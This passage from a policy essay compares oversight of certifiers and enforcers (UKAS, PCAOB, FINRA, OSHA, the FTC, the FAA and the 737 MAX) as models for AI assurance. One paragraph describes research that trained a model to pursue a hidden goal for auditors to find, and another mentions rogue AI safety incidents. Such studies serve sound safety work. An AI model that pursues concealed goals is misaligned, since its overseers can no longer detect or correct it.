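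If certifiers also needed a license from a regulator, a lenient decision by UKAS would no longer be enough for them to operate. The regulator would also have legal powers that UKAS lacks. But it could easily treat accreditation as proof of competence and grant the license automatically, in which case licensing would add little. To judge certifiers independently, the regulator would need its own assessors and some results that didn't come from UKAS, such as repeat tests of products already on sale.

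None of this is law yet. The UK government's *Progress report September 2026* (2026) lists the single regulator and the certification reforms as still in progress, more than nine years after the fire. In January 2026 the government moved the Building Safety Regulator into a new public body, and it plans to build the single regulator from that body. The government admitted in its white paper on construction products that the old system had been designed to reduce trade barriers. The EU's accreditation rules also serve trade as well as safety, by letting a certificate from one country count in all the others. An accreditor that serves trade well makes certificates widely accepted, and a government can mistake that acceptance for evidence that the certificates are reliable.

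### Company auditors and the PCAOB

The United States has a much more powerful overseer for the firms that audit public companies. These firms do the certifier's job by reporting whether a company's accounts follow the accounting rules. The company pays for the audit, and investors rely on the report.

Until 2002 the auditing profession largely supervised itself. Its own association wrote the auditing standards, and the large firms reviewed each other. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding huge debts. At about the same time, the rival firm Deloitte finished reviewing Andersen and gave it a clean report.

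Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The board is a private nonprofit corporation, but its powers come from law. It registers audit firms, writes audit standards and inspects firms, and it can fine firms that break the rules or bar them from auditing public companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that polices financial markets, appoints the board's members, approves its rules and budget, and hears appeals against its penalties.

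The board therefore holds nearly every role toward auditors. The arrangement is quite different for the companies they audit:

| Role | Toward public companies | Toward audit firms |
|---|---|---|
| Standard setting | The Financial Accounting Standards Board, a private body, writes the accounting rules | The PCAOB writes the auditing rules, with the SEC's approval |
| Checking | A private audit firm examines the accounts | The PCAOB inspects the firm and some of its audits |
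| Permission to check | The PCAOB registers the audit firm | Not applicable |
| Enforcement | The SEC | The PCAOB, with the SEC above it |

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets, checks and enforces the rules for auditors in the US. Combining these roles in one body helps to keep them separate in the oversight of companies, because investors can rely on private firms to check companies' accounts, with the SEC in reserve, only if a strong enough body oversees those firms. The PCAOB doesn't certify any company's accounts, so it has no certificate of its own to defend when it finds a bad audit. The British government wanted to avoid the same conflict of interest in construction.

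The funding is also better than in most systems. Public companies and securities brokers must pay the board a fee, even if they dislike its decisions. Audit firms can't choose a more lenient overseer. But the law still lets companies choose and pay their auditors, and it tried to deter dishonesty through inspections and penalties. In the earlier calculation, inspections raise *q*, the chance of discovery, and penalties raise *L*, the certifier's loss.

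#### What inspectors find

The board inspects firms with more than 100 public clients every year and most others at least every three years. Inspectors select some of a firm's audits and examine the working papers. The most serious finding is that the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it. The board's figures for all the firms it inspected show how common this is:

| Inspection year | Audits with this deficiency |
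|---|---|
| 2021 | 34% |
| 2022 | 40% |
| 2023 | 46% |
| 2024 | 39% |

The four largest American firms did better, at 26% in 2023 and 20% in 2024. An auditor can skip necessary work on accounts that happen to be right, and inspectors deliberately pick risky audits, so these figures don't show that a fifth of large companies publish false accounts. The rates are still high for a profession with settled standards and two decades of inspections.

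High deficiency rates might mean that inspection has failed, or that it works well enough to find problems that used to go unnoticed. Phillip Lamoreaux's *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016) provides better evidence by comparing auditors in foreign countries that allowed the board's inspections with auditors in those that blocked them. Auditors whom the board could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its financial controls. The countries differ in other ways, but the result supports the idea that the prospect of inspection makes auditors more careful.

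The public sees only part of what inspectors learn. The board publishes deficiencies without naming the companies involved, and it keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm fixes the problems within a year. This secrecy may encourage firms to cooperate, but it also makes it harder for investors to favor better firms.

#### The leak to KPMG

Inspection works best when a firm can't predict which audits the inspectors will choose. KPMG, one of the four largest firms, had been doing badly in inspections. In 2015 it hired a board employee who brought confidential inspection information with him. People who still worked at the board later gave him lists of the audits it planned to inspect. KPMG partners used the lists to review those audits and improve the paperwork before the inspectors arrived.

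The scheme came to light in 2017. In 2019 KPMG agreed to pay $50 million to settle SEC charges over the leak and over cheating by its staff on training exams. The leak resulted from ordinary career moves between the overseer and the firms it oversaw. The waiting periods that Brundage and colleagues recommend for AI auditing would have made such a leak harder.

#### Attempts to abolish or reshape the board

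The SEC's control protects the board from the audit industry but exposes it to politics. In 2010 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that had made the board's members especially hard to dismiss. The SEC replaced all five members after the KPMG scandal, then removed the chair in 2021 and invited candidates for every seat. In July 2025 the next chair, Erica Williams, left at the request of a new SEC chairman, and the SEC again began replacing members. It also cut the board's budget and its members' salaries.

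In May 2025 the House of Representatives went further and passed a budget bill that would have abolished the board and given its work to the SEC. The Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on procedure, ruled that the provision didn't belong in a budget bill, and the Senate removed it.

Supporters of abolition argue that the board duplicates the SEC and costs companies too much. Critics fear that the SEC would lose experienced inspectors and give audits less attention because of its other work. Abolition might affect independence less than either side suggests, because the SEC already controls the board's members, rules and money. But a separate board makes political interference more visible, since dismissing its chair attracts more attention than moving inspectors to other duties inside a large agency probably would.

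### Is AI assessment ready for accreditation?

The PCAOB can inspect an audit because auditors have written standards to follow and inspectors can check whether they followed them. UKAS can similarly assess certifiers of AI management systems against ISO/IEC 42006. No equivalent standard exists for judging whether a frontier model is safe enough to release. An accreditor could check that a frontier model evaluator has qualified staff and no conflicts of interest, but it would have trouble judging whether the evaluator's conclusions were sound.

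The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) came to a similar view of AI assurance, the broader practice of measuring how trustworthy AI systems are and reporting the results. Britain had an estimated 524 companies offering AI assurance, but customers couldn't easily tell which were good. Some people held certificates of competence, though none came from a UKAS-accredited organization. The roadmap also cites a World Privacy Forum report that up to 38% of AI governance tools might use measurements that could cause harm.

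The government considered three ways to raise quality: certifying individual professionals, certifying the processes they use, or accrediting whole firms. It decided the market wasn't mature enough for the last two. Firms offered such different services that general requirements would be hard to write, and there were few standards to certify against. Certifying a process might also suggest that experts agreed on it when they didn't, and could make the process harder to update. For comparison, certification under the Common Criteria, an established computer security scheme, typically took six months to a year.

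The government started with the profession. It asked a group of organizations to write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, and to map what information assessors need from their clients. *One year on*, a notice from the trade association techUK for an event in September 2026, says that BCS, the British professional body for computing, chairs the group. This cautious plan suits the ordinary business uses of AI that make up most of the market. It does much less about frontier models, because a code of ethics doesn't give even an honest evaluator a method for measuring a danger.

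#### Disagreement among the assessors

*Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) describes how unsettled the field is. For the paper, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, and the US-based Center for Democracy and Technology interviewed 15 people who work on AI auditing, evaluation, standards or training. The sample is too small to show how common a view is, but the interviews reveal disagreements that an accreditor would have to resolve.

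The interviewees broadly agreed on the purpose of assurance and on assessors' need to understand technology, law and risk management. They disagreed about what the job involves. Some with experience in finance wanted to reserve the word "audit" for a precisely defined exercise, while others used it for any service they sold. One practitioner said that the methods for evaluating AI agents, which act with some independence, were "80% non-overlapping" with those for existing generative models. An accreditor that approved an evaluator for one kind of system would therefore learn little about its ability to assess another.

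Interviewees also disagreed about who should give approval, and many suggested their own organizations. Most thought that a government or national accreditation body should back any scheme. Groves and colleagues warn that without a trusted body, people with other motives could take control of the industry. As in Stigler's account of regulation, firms that help write the first entry requirements may design them around their own methods and keep out newer competitors, even ones that are better at finding dangerous behavior.

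Waiting for agreement isn't obviously safer, since developers will hire assessors in the meantime. Some interviewees preferred an imperfect standard to none, while others feared that such a standard would reduce assurance to box-ticking. New York City's law on AI hiring tools offers support for both views. It requires an independent bias audit, which must compare how often a tool selects people from different groups. An accreditor could easily check whether auditors calculate this correctly. But the law doesn't require auditors to test whether the tool is accurate, so a competent, accredited auditor could report no bias in a tool that picks applicants almost at random.

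ISO/IEC 42001 has a different weakness. An auditor told Groves and colleagues that a company could meet some of its criteria with either very little work or an enormous amount. Accreditation would make certification against such criteria more consistent but couldn't make the criteria stricter.

#### What an accreditor could test now

Proficiency tests, which are used to check laboratories, may also work for AI evaluators. Someone would train a model to have a hidden flaw, give it to several evaluators and see who finds it. Researchers at Anthropic tried this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue a secret goal and asked four teams to investigate it without telling them the goal. Three teams found it. The fourth, which had no access to the model's internal workings or training data, did not.

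An exercise like this measures results, so people don't have to agree on a method first. It would also show how much an evaluator's success depends on access, and an accreditor could write the necessary access into the approved scope. For instance, it might approve a team to look for hidden goals only when the developer provides the training data. The main weakness is that a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arises by accident. Evaluators would also learn to look for the kinds of flaw that accreditors like to plant, so someone independent would have to keep inventing new ones.

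For now, a government could accredit evaluators for narrow tasks with known answers, and judge their security and independence separately. Accreditation should expire after perhaps a year, or sooner if a new kind of system makes the test irrelevant. Some American laws and bills would instead have government license outside bodies, called independent verification organizations (IVOs), to assess AI developers or systems. Whoever grants those licenses will have to decide how to treat honest, well-qualified evaluators whose methods nobody can yet confirm.

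## Enforcement: who can penalize or stop a developer

Approving good evaluators achieves little if nobody acts on their findings. Acting on them requires several legal powers, which one body can hold or several can share.

| Power | What it allows | Usual limit |
|---|---|---|
| Demanding information | Ordering a developer to hand over documents, data or testimony | The developer can ask a court to narrow or cancel the demand |
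| Investigating | Entering offices, questioning staff, testing systems | Inspectors may need a warrant if the company refuses entry |
| Charging | Formally accusing a developer of breaking a particular rule | The accuser needs evidence, and can afford only some cases |
| Judging | Deciding what happened and whether it broke the rule | A higher court can review the decision |
| Penalizing | Imposing fines or banning a company from the business | A statute usually caps the penalty |
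| Halting | Stopping an activity, sometimes before any judgment | A court must approve the order or review it soon afterwards |

The power to stop a developer matters most when a model can't be recalled after release, and countries are cautious about who gets that power. An American workplace safety inspector who finds people in imminent danger has to ask a federal court to stop the work. A mine inspector can order the miners out at once, and the mine's operator can appeal later. The rule for mines looks better suited to frontier AI, because a mistaken pause costs money, while a mistaken release may be impossible to undo. The proposed FRONTIER Act in the United States includes emergency orders. But a government could abuse the power to issue them, so they need short time limits and fast review by a court.

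### What happens to a bad finding

Certifiers usually have none of these powers. They see a developer's records under a contract, and at most they can refuse or withdraw a certificate. *AI Gatekeepers* (Langenbucher, 2026) applies to AI an older theory that auditors and other "gatekeepers" in finance can disrupt a client's misconduct by withholding their cooperation. This gives a certifier real leverage when the law requires its approval, but a client can do without approval that is optional. Most providers of high-risk systems under the EU's AI Act may assess themselves, so a notified body that refuses a certificate often can't keep the product off the market.

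Giving a certifier more power than this would be risky, because it could then fine one developer while competing for another's business. The alternative is to ensure that its findings reach someone who does have power, which many systems fail to do. In 2007 and 2008 the Peanut Corporation of America repeatedly received test results showing salmonella in food from its plant in Georgia. In some cases it ordered another test, got a clean result and shipped the food. No law required the company or the private laboratories to report the first result to a regulator. The outbreak that followed sickened more than 700 people and killed nine. Georgia then passed a law requiring food manufacturers to report such results within 24 hours.

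American law has a stricter procedure for financial auditors. An auditor who finds signs of a serious illegal act must tell the company's managers and its audit committee. If they don't fix the problem, the auditor reports to the full board, which has one business day to inform the SEC. If the board doesn't, the auditor must send the report to the SEC by the end of the next business day. AI certifiers could follow the same steps when a developer ignores a dangerous test result.

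Even this procedure can end with a report, because the SEC doesn't have to act on it. A regulator needs some freedom to choose its cases, but a law could require it to answer a serious finding in writing by a fixed date. A captured regulator could still make excuses, but they would be on the record.

### One agency with internal walls

Some American agencies can investigate a company, charge it and judge the case. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, can try a company before a judge on its own staff and order it to change its conduct. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 is meant to make this fair by separating these roles within an agency. Staff who investigate or prosecute a case may not supervise the judge or help decide that case or any factually related one. The agency may not rate the judge's performance.

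This separation doesn't extend to the FTC's commissioners, who vote to bring a case and later hear any appeal from the judge's decision. In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), which concerned a medical board that investigated a doctor and then proposed to suspend his license, the Supreme Court held that combining these jobs isn't unfair by itself. Joshua Wright, then an FTC commissioner, complained in 2015 that the commission had ruled for its own staff in every such appeal for nearly twenty years. The commission may have brought only strong cases, but a company that saw this record could reasonably doubt that an appeal was worth the expense.

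The main advantage of this arrangement is that people who understand the technology stay involved until the end, which matters while AI experts are scarce. But American courts have made it harder to use for fines. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that anyone the SEC wants to fine for securities fraud has a right to a jury trial, because the claim resembles an ordinary fraud suit. A new AI agency would probably face the same objection if it used its own judges to fine developers for misleading the public. It would have a stronger argument for imposing fines without a jury under new technical rules, since the Court did not overturn a 1977 decision that allowed this for workplace safety fines.

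### A separate judge for workplace safety

When Congress created a national workplace safety system in 1970, business groups didn't want the Labor Department to judge cases under its own rules. Congress therefore gave that job to a separate three-member body, the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, which hears the case if an employer contests a citation. The Secretary of Labor writes the standards and prosecutes employers through the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA).

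This protects employers from a prosecutor who is also the judge. But the two bodies may read an ambiguous standard differently, and the 1970 law didn't specify whose reading should prevail.

The Supreme Court settled this in *Martin v. OSHRC* (1991). An OSHA inspector had found that a Colorado steelmaker, CF&I, gave 28 workers respirators that fitted too loosely to protect them from carcinogenic coke-oven fumes. The Secretary cited CF&I under one part of the coke-oven standard. The review commission decided that this part didn't cover the failure and threw out the citation. An appeals court agreed, but the Supreme Court unanimously held that the Secretary's reading prevails if it is reasonable.

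The Court gave several reasons. The Secretary writes the standards, and so is better placed to know their purpose. The Secretary's staff also see far more workplaces than the commission, which hears only the cases that employers contest. And if both bodies could make policy by interpreting the rules, Congress wouldn't know whom to hold responsible. The commission can still decide the facts and reject a reading by the Secretary that is unreasonable or gave the employer no fair warning.

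A standard objection is that an agency that enforces its own rules can write a vague one and decide what it means during a prosecution. In *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), the Supreme Court partly addressed this objection by telling judges to accept an agency's reading only if the rule is still ambiguous after they have tried hard to interpret it themselves.

The dispute would be worse for AI, where rules use many vague words like "significant" and "appropriate". If a private committee writes a standard, a certifier applies it, an agency prosecutes and a tribunal judges, all four may interpret it. The law that divides the roles should state whose interpretation is binding. Choosing the agency's would keep one body responsible, provided the agency had to publish its interpretations before it punished anyone for ignoring them.

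A separate judge can also slow enforcement. An employer who contests a citation in good faith generally doesn't have to fix the hazard until the case ends. The review commission needs two members to decide a case, but it fell to one in April 2023 and had none two years later. These vacancies weakened the commission without anyone having to corrupt it. A similar tribunal for AI would need a rule for what happens when it can't decide cases, and a developer's appeal shouldn't automatically suspend an order to contain a dangerous model.

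### Private bodies that punish their members

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private nonprofit that oversees more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. It is a self-regulatory organization, a body that an industry funds to write and enforce rules for its own members. Firms that deal with the public generally have to join. FINRA can demand their records, bring charges against them, fine them and expel them. A panel that usually includes two people from the industry hears each case. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, then to a federal court.

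Some people want a FINRA for AI because FINRA can pay staff more than the government can and learns a lot from members it examines regularly. But its record raises doubts about both capture and competence. A committee that FINRA appointed in 2009 found that FINRA had received credible warnings from at least five sources about Allen Stanford, who sold $7 billion of fraudulent certificates of deposit. The SEC, a public enforcer, also had early warnings about Stanford and didn't do obviously better.

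#### Alpine Securities

American courts have recently examined closely how much public power a private body may hold. In 2022 a FINRA panel found that Alpine Securities, a small Utah firm, had misused its customers' money and securities, ordered it to stop, and voted to expel it. While Alpine appealed, FINRA accused it of ignoring the order and began a faster expulsion proceeding.

An appeal to the SEC suspends most FINRA penalties, but it doesn't automatically suspend an expulsion, so Alpine could have gone out of business before any government official had looked at the case. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that Alpine was likely to succeed in arguing that this gave too much government power to a private body. The court let FINRA continue its proceeding but barred it from expelling Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the decision. One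 of the three judges would have stopped the whole proceeding.

The ruling was preliminary and covered only one severe penalty, so it did not affect most of FINRA's work. The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's broader challenge in June 2025. *FINRA Under Fire*, by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, reports that the Justice Department opposed the petition without defending FINRA's structure. The department argued instead that the case was an "especially poor vehicle for review" (Venable, *Supreme Court Denies Certiorari to Decide FINRA Authority*, 2025). When the case returned to the trial court, Judge Beryl Howell dismissed all of Alpine's claims. She held that FINRA is a private body subordinate to the SEC, according to AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*.

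#### Horseracing

The sharper disagreement is over the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a private corporation that Congress empowered in 2020 to write and enforce national rules on doping and track safety under the FTC's oversight. At first the FTC had to approve any rule consistent with the law, even if it thought the rule unwise. When people objected to a rule on horseshoes, the FTC replied that it had no power to question the authority's views. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, struck down the arrangement in 2022. Congress then let the FTC change or cancel the authority's rules.

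The Fifth Circuit thought that change fixed the rulemaking but not the enforcement. Judge Stuart Kyle Duncan (2026), in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black*, wrote that a private body may use government power only if it works under an agency with "authority and surveillance" over it. The horseracing authority can investigate, issue subpoenas, conduct searches, levy fines and ask courts for injunctions, "all without the FTC's say-so". A firm can ask the FTC to review a penalty afterwards, but the court did not think this was enough.

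The Sixth Circuit had upheld the same law in December 2025, reasoning in *State of Oklahoma v. United States* that the FTC has the final say over both the rules and their enforcement. Oklahoma and its fellow challengers asked the Supreme Court in May 2026 to review that ruling, according to the docket for *Oklahoma v. United States* (2026).

The two courts disagree about when a public agency must step in. Under the Sixth Circuit's approach, a private AI regulator could punish a developer before the agency reviewed the penalty. The Fifth Circuit's approach would require the agency to control the investigation too. A cautious designer would let the private body draft rules, inspect developers and recommend penalties, but leave subpoenas, fines and orders to halt to the agency. This would be somewhat slower, but a developer couldn't delay enforcement by challenging the private body's right to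 exist.

### Splitting by objective in Britain

The examples so far divide enforcement by role, with one body bringing charges and another judging them. Britain instead split its financial regulator by subject in 2013. Until then, the Financial Services Authority was responsible both for keeping banks solvent and for how firms treated their customers. In a 2011 report on the collapse of Royal Bank of Scotland, it admitted that it had paid too little attention to banks' capital and liquidity.

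In April 2013 two new bodies took over. The Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, oversees the safety and soundness of banks, insurers and the largest investment firms. The Financial Conduct Authority protects consumers and markets, and supervises the finances of smaller firms. Each writes rules, supervises firms and penalizes those that break the rules, so each still combines most of the roles.

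Dividing regulators by objective addresses the problem Biber described, in which an agency neglects the goal that is harder to measure. The managers who oversee solvency no longer have to divide their attention between it and customer complaints. This division protects much less against capture, because a bank that won over the prudential regulator would have won over the only body whose main job is to oversee the bank's solvency.

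One failure can also concern both regulators. In 2018 TSB, a British bank, moved its customers to a new computer system and locked many of them out of their accounts. In 2022, after a joint investigation, the conduct regulator fined it £29.75 million and the prudential regulator fined it another £18.9 million. Sometimes the regulators' goals conflict, for example when a large penalty for mistreating customers might bring down a bank. Parliament anticipated this and let the prudential regulator block certain actions by the conduct regulator if they would threaten financial stability.

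A government can divide AI regulation by objective first and then by role within each part. One authority could handle catastrophic risks and another everyday harms such as fraud or discrimination, which would stop frequent consumer complaints from drawing attention away from rare disasters. The catastrophic-risk authority would still need an independent judge and someone outside it who could see the same evidence. The British regulators have committees, separate from their investigators, that decide contested cases, and firms can take those decisions to a tribunal.

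### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

The FTC's 2026 investigation of AI developers is a test of enforcement without an agreed safety standard. Walker (2026, *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*) reported the investigation on September 30, amid scrutiny of AI security incidents that the public had not known about. Two weeks later, the agency sent both companies subpoenas (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). Each runs to more than 50 pages and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to an unnamed person familiar with the investigation (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports*). OpenAI promised to "engage constructively" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*). The FTC has not charged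 either company.

The agency is relying on a general law against unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits don't outweigh.

Suppose a developer tells customers that it tests every model for dangerous abilities before release, and then skips the tests. The FTC can call this deception without deciding which tests are good. If the developer never promised any tests, the FTC has to argue that releasing the model was unfair, which requires proving that the release was likely to injure consumers. That is much harder to prove for a rare catastrophe than for a leak of personal data. The law is therefore easiest to enforce against developers that make specific promises, which gives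 developers another reason to keep their frameworks vague.

The FTC had no specific data security standard to apply when it ordered LabMD, a medical laboratory that had exposed patients' records, to set up a "reasonable" security program. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out the order because it didn't tell LabMD what to do, so no judge could later decide whether LabMD had obeyed. The FTC has since written more specific orders. An order telling an AI developer to adopt "reasonable" safeguards could fail in the same way, while an order to run named tests and keep the records would be easier to enforce.

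The FTC's penalties are also limited. It generally can't fine a company for a first violation of the general law, though it can fine one that breaks an earlier order. It can ask a court to stop a harmful practice, but it would have to explain to the judge why the model is dangerous.

General law still has the large advantage of already existing. The FTC could demand internal records within weeks of the incidents becoming public, while European committees were still drafting. But the breadth of general law also lets the agency choose its targets freely. In March 2025, President Trump fired both of its Democratic commissioners. Without a fixed standard to judge cases against, outsiders will find it hard to tell a sound investigation from a political one.

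The investigation may also affect evaluators. According to Bot Mutiny, the FTC plans to send demands to third-party AI organizations. If those organizations include the groups that test models, their confidential findings would finally reach an agency with legal power. Developers might then be more careful about what they let testers see.

### Making certifiers liable

Courts can also pressure certifiers by making them pay for harm they should have prevented, which raises *L*, the certifier's loss from a false report in the earlier calculation. Under negligence, a certifier pays only if it was careless, while under strict liability it pays whenever something it approved causes harm.

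Langenbucher sets out the classic economic case for strict liability for certifiers. Under strict liability, courts don't have to decide how careful a certifier should have been. The people who sue aren't parties to the contract between the certifier and its client, so those two can't agree in advance to waive the claims. The client itself might not want to sue a certifier that took part in its wrongdoing.

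The case weakens when the harm could be larger than the certifier's assets. Suppose a basic check costs $1 million and leaves a 2% chance that a dangerous model passes and does $1 billion of damage. A thorough check costs $6 million and leaves a 1% chance. The certifier has $300 million to lose, and it chooses whichever check costs it less on average, counting damages:

| Rule | Basic check | Thorough check | Certifier's choice |
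|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost to society | $21 million | $16 million | (Thorough is better) |
| Strict liability | $7 million | $9 million | Basic |
| Negligence, if courts require the thorough check | $7 million | $6 million | Thorough |
| Immunity | $1 million | $6 million | Basic |

Under strict liability, the certifier would do the thorough check only if it had more than $500 million to lose. Under a negligence rule, $250 million would be enough, because a careful certifier isn't liable. But a negligence rule works only if courts know what a thorough check is, and they have no settled standard for frontier AI. A certifier might then do many cheap things that look careful in court and skip an expensive test that would find the danger.

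Langenbucher argues that strict liability suits AI certifiers even worse than it suits auditors. Key terms such as "fairness" have no settled meaning, so nobody can predict who would win a lawsuit, and insurance would be expensive. The public may read a narrow certificate as approval of the whole product. A certifier with limited access to a model is rarely the one who could prevent the harm at the lowest cost. Strict liability could also drive away honest clients. If one client in ten is dishonest and each dishonest client adds $20 million in expected damages, a certifier that can't tell them apart has to charge every client an extra $2 million. The argument about access is the most persuasive, but it would be weaker if the law gave certifiers full access to the developer's systems.

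The lawsuits over PIP's breast implants show how unpredictable negligence claims can be. Unlike the French courts, German courts cleared TÜV Rheinland, finding that it could rely on the manufacturer's documents. The AI Act leaves a similar gap for injured third parties. It requires notified bodies to carry insurance, but Langenbucher thinks this probably covers only claims by the provider that hired them. She would rely mainly on accreditation, independence rules and publication of test methods.

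Immunity has the opposite effect on *L*, and what it covers matters a great deal. In the United States, private parties can't sue auditors over the contents of the reports on illegal acts that auditors must send to the SEC. This removes a reason to keep quiet but leaves auditors liable for careless audits. A law that protected AI certifiers from all claims would also protect the careless ones. Protecting developers that hold a certificate could be worse, because certificates would become more valuable and developers would search harder for a lenient certifier. Any bill that offers immunity in connection with independent verification organizations, as the FRONTIER Act does, has to deal with these incentives, for example by limiting the protection to honest reports of danger and withdrawing it from anyone who hid evidence or ignored an obvious warning.

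## Aviation: one authority that sets rules, certifies and enforces

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes the safety rules for American civil aircraft, decides whether each design meets them, supervises the factories and penalizes companies that break the rules, so it can act against a manufacturer without another body's finding. It also lets manufacturers' own employees do much of the checking, and this delegation has caused at least as much trouble as combining these roles in one agency.

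A new airliner needs three approvals. A type certificate covers the design. The manufacturer and the FAA agree which rules apply and how the company will show that it meets each one, then the company does the tests and analysis. Boeing applied for the 737 MAX's certificate in June 2012 and received it in March 2017. A production certificate lets the company build copies of the design. An airworthiness certificate confirms that an individual plane matches the design and is safe to fly. Once planes are in service, the FAA can order airlines to inspect or modify them, and it can ground an entire model. It can also fine companies and suspend or revoke their certificates.

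### Promotion and accident investigation

In 1958 Congress gave the FAA a duty to promote civil aviation, which created the kind of conflict between goals that Biber describes. In May 1996 a ValuJet airliner crashed in the Florida Everglades and killed all 110 people on board. FAA staff had already documented serious safety problems at the airline, but the agency had let it keep flying. That October, Congress removed the word "promoting" from the agency's duties and made safety its highest priority.

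Even after the 1996 amendment, the law still directs the FAA to encourage and develop civil aviation, and the legislators who negotiated the final text wrote that they didn't intend to change the agency's organization or functions. The amendment therefore provides little evidence about whether separating promotion from safety works.

Congress separated accident investigation from regulation more completely. The National Transportation Safety Board began in 1967 with administrative ties to the Transportation Department, which also contains the FAA. A 1974 law made the board fully independent, because an investigator may have to conclude that the department's own rules or inspectors contributed to a crash. The board can recommend changes but can't require the FAA to make them. The department must respond within 90 days but may refuse. The board's one judicial job is to hear appeals from pilots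 and others whose certificates the FAA has suspended or revoked.

Other countries have similar boards. Indonesia's safety board led the investigation of the first 737 MAX crash, according to a hearing memo from the U.S. House of Representatives (2019). The American board took part, and in September 2019 it criticized manufacturers' assumptions about how quickly pilots respond to several alarms at once. The FAA (2021) had to address the board's resulting recommendations in its review of the plane's return to service.

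### How delegation works

Federal law lets the FAA delegate examinations, tests and inspections to qualified people outside government. Delegation to Boeing is older than the FAA, according to American Machinist's *FAA Allowing Boeing to Certify 737s, 787s*. The FAA delegates mainly because manufacturers employ far more specialists than the government does. In 2019 the FAA's acting head told senators that doing all the work in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion.

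The FAA used to appoint individual engineers at a manufacturer, who dealt directly with its own engineers. In 2005 it created Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), under which it authorizes the company instead. Boeing joined the program in 2009. It works as follows:

1. The company sets up a special unit, and the FAA approves a manual that says what the unit may do.
2. The company picks employees for the unit. Since a 2020 reform, the FAA has to approve them individually.
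3. For each new design, the FAA decides which findings to keep and which to delegate.
4. A member of the unit reviews the company's tests and analysis. If the member signs that the design meets a rule, the signature counts as the FAA's own finding.
5. An FAA office supervises the unit. It can take work back, and the FAA can suspend the authorization or refuse to renew it.

Boeing pays and manages these employees, which gives it even more power over them than a factory in Gujarat had over its auditor. Their work is first-party in ISO/IEC terms, but it has the legal force of a government decision. The FAA keeps the power to write rules, issue the type certificate and decide how much to delegate.

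Boeing surveyed its representatives in 2016, while the 737 MAX was going through certification. Of those who responded, 39% perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it, according to the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which followed an 18-month investigation by the committee's Democratic staff.

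### The 737 MAX

The 737 was first certified in 1967. To compete with a new Airbus, Boeing fitted the 737 MAX with larger engines in a different position, which changed how the plane handled. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to keep the handling consistent with earlier 737s (FAA, *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report*, 2022). Airlines wanted this consistency so they could avoid retraining pilots in simulators, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if its pilots needed that training.

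MCAS automatically moved part of the tail to push the nose down. Boeing first designed it for tight turns at high speed. That version could move the tail surface by about 0.6 degrees and activated only if two kinds of measurement agreed. Boeing later extended MCAS to low speeds, where it could move the surface by 2.5 degrees at a time. The new version relied on one sensor, which measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly.

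The House Transportation Committee's findings show how little of this history reached the people who were supposed to judge the design:

| Date | What happened at Boeing | What reached the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | A test pilot takes more than 10 seconds to respond to a false activation in a simulator, and calls the result "catastrophic" | No evidence that any of the four Boeing representatives who knew of the result passed it on |
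| June 2013 | Employees plan to describe MCAS as part of an existing system, to avoid extra certification and training | No evidence that the representative who agreed to the plan told the FAA |
| March 2016 | Managers approve the more powerful version | Hours later, the FAA agrees to drop MCAS from the pilots' manual, without its officials knowing about the redesign |
| 2016 | A representative raises concerns about a faulty sensor and repeated activation | The representative doesn't tell the FAA |

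FAA staff who took part in test flights learned about the changes to MCAS, but the engineers responsible for certifying the plane did not, according to Courthouse News. Boeing never submitted certification documents showing how much stronger MCAS had become (AIN, *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA*, 2020). *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021) reports that the FAA also relied on the manufacturer to point out which changes were significant, and Boeing didn't flag MCAS.

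The FAA at first kept responsibility for approving the safety assessment that covered MCAS, then delegated it to Boeing. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the project's 91 certification plans. FAA engineers could have taken back responsibility for MCAS at any time, but had no particular reason to because they still thought it was a minor feature.

On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor activated MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The pilots counteracted it more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people aboard. Nine days later, the FAA sent airlines an emergency directive about existing procedures for this kind of failure, but it didn't mention MCAS. In December, an FAA analysis estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a software fix. The agency let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on one. On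 March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after another false reading activated MCAS, killing 157 people. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did.

### What the inquiries concluded

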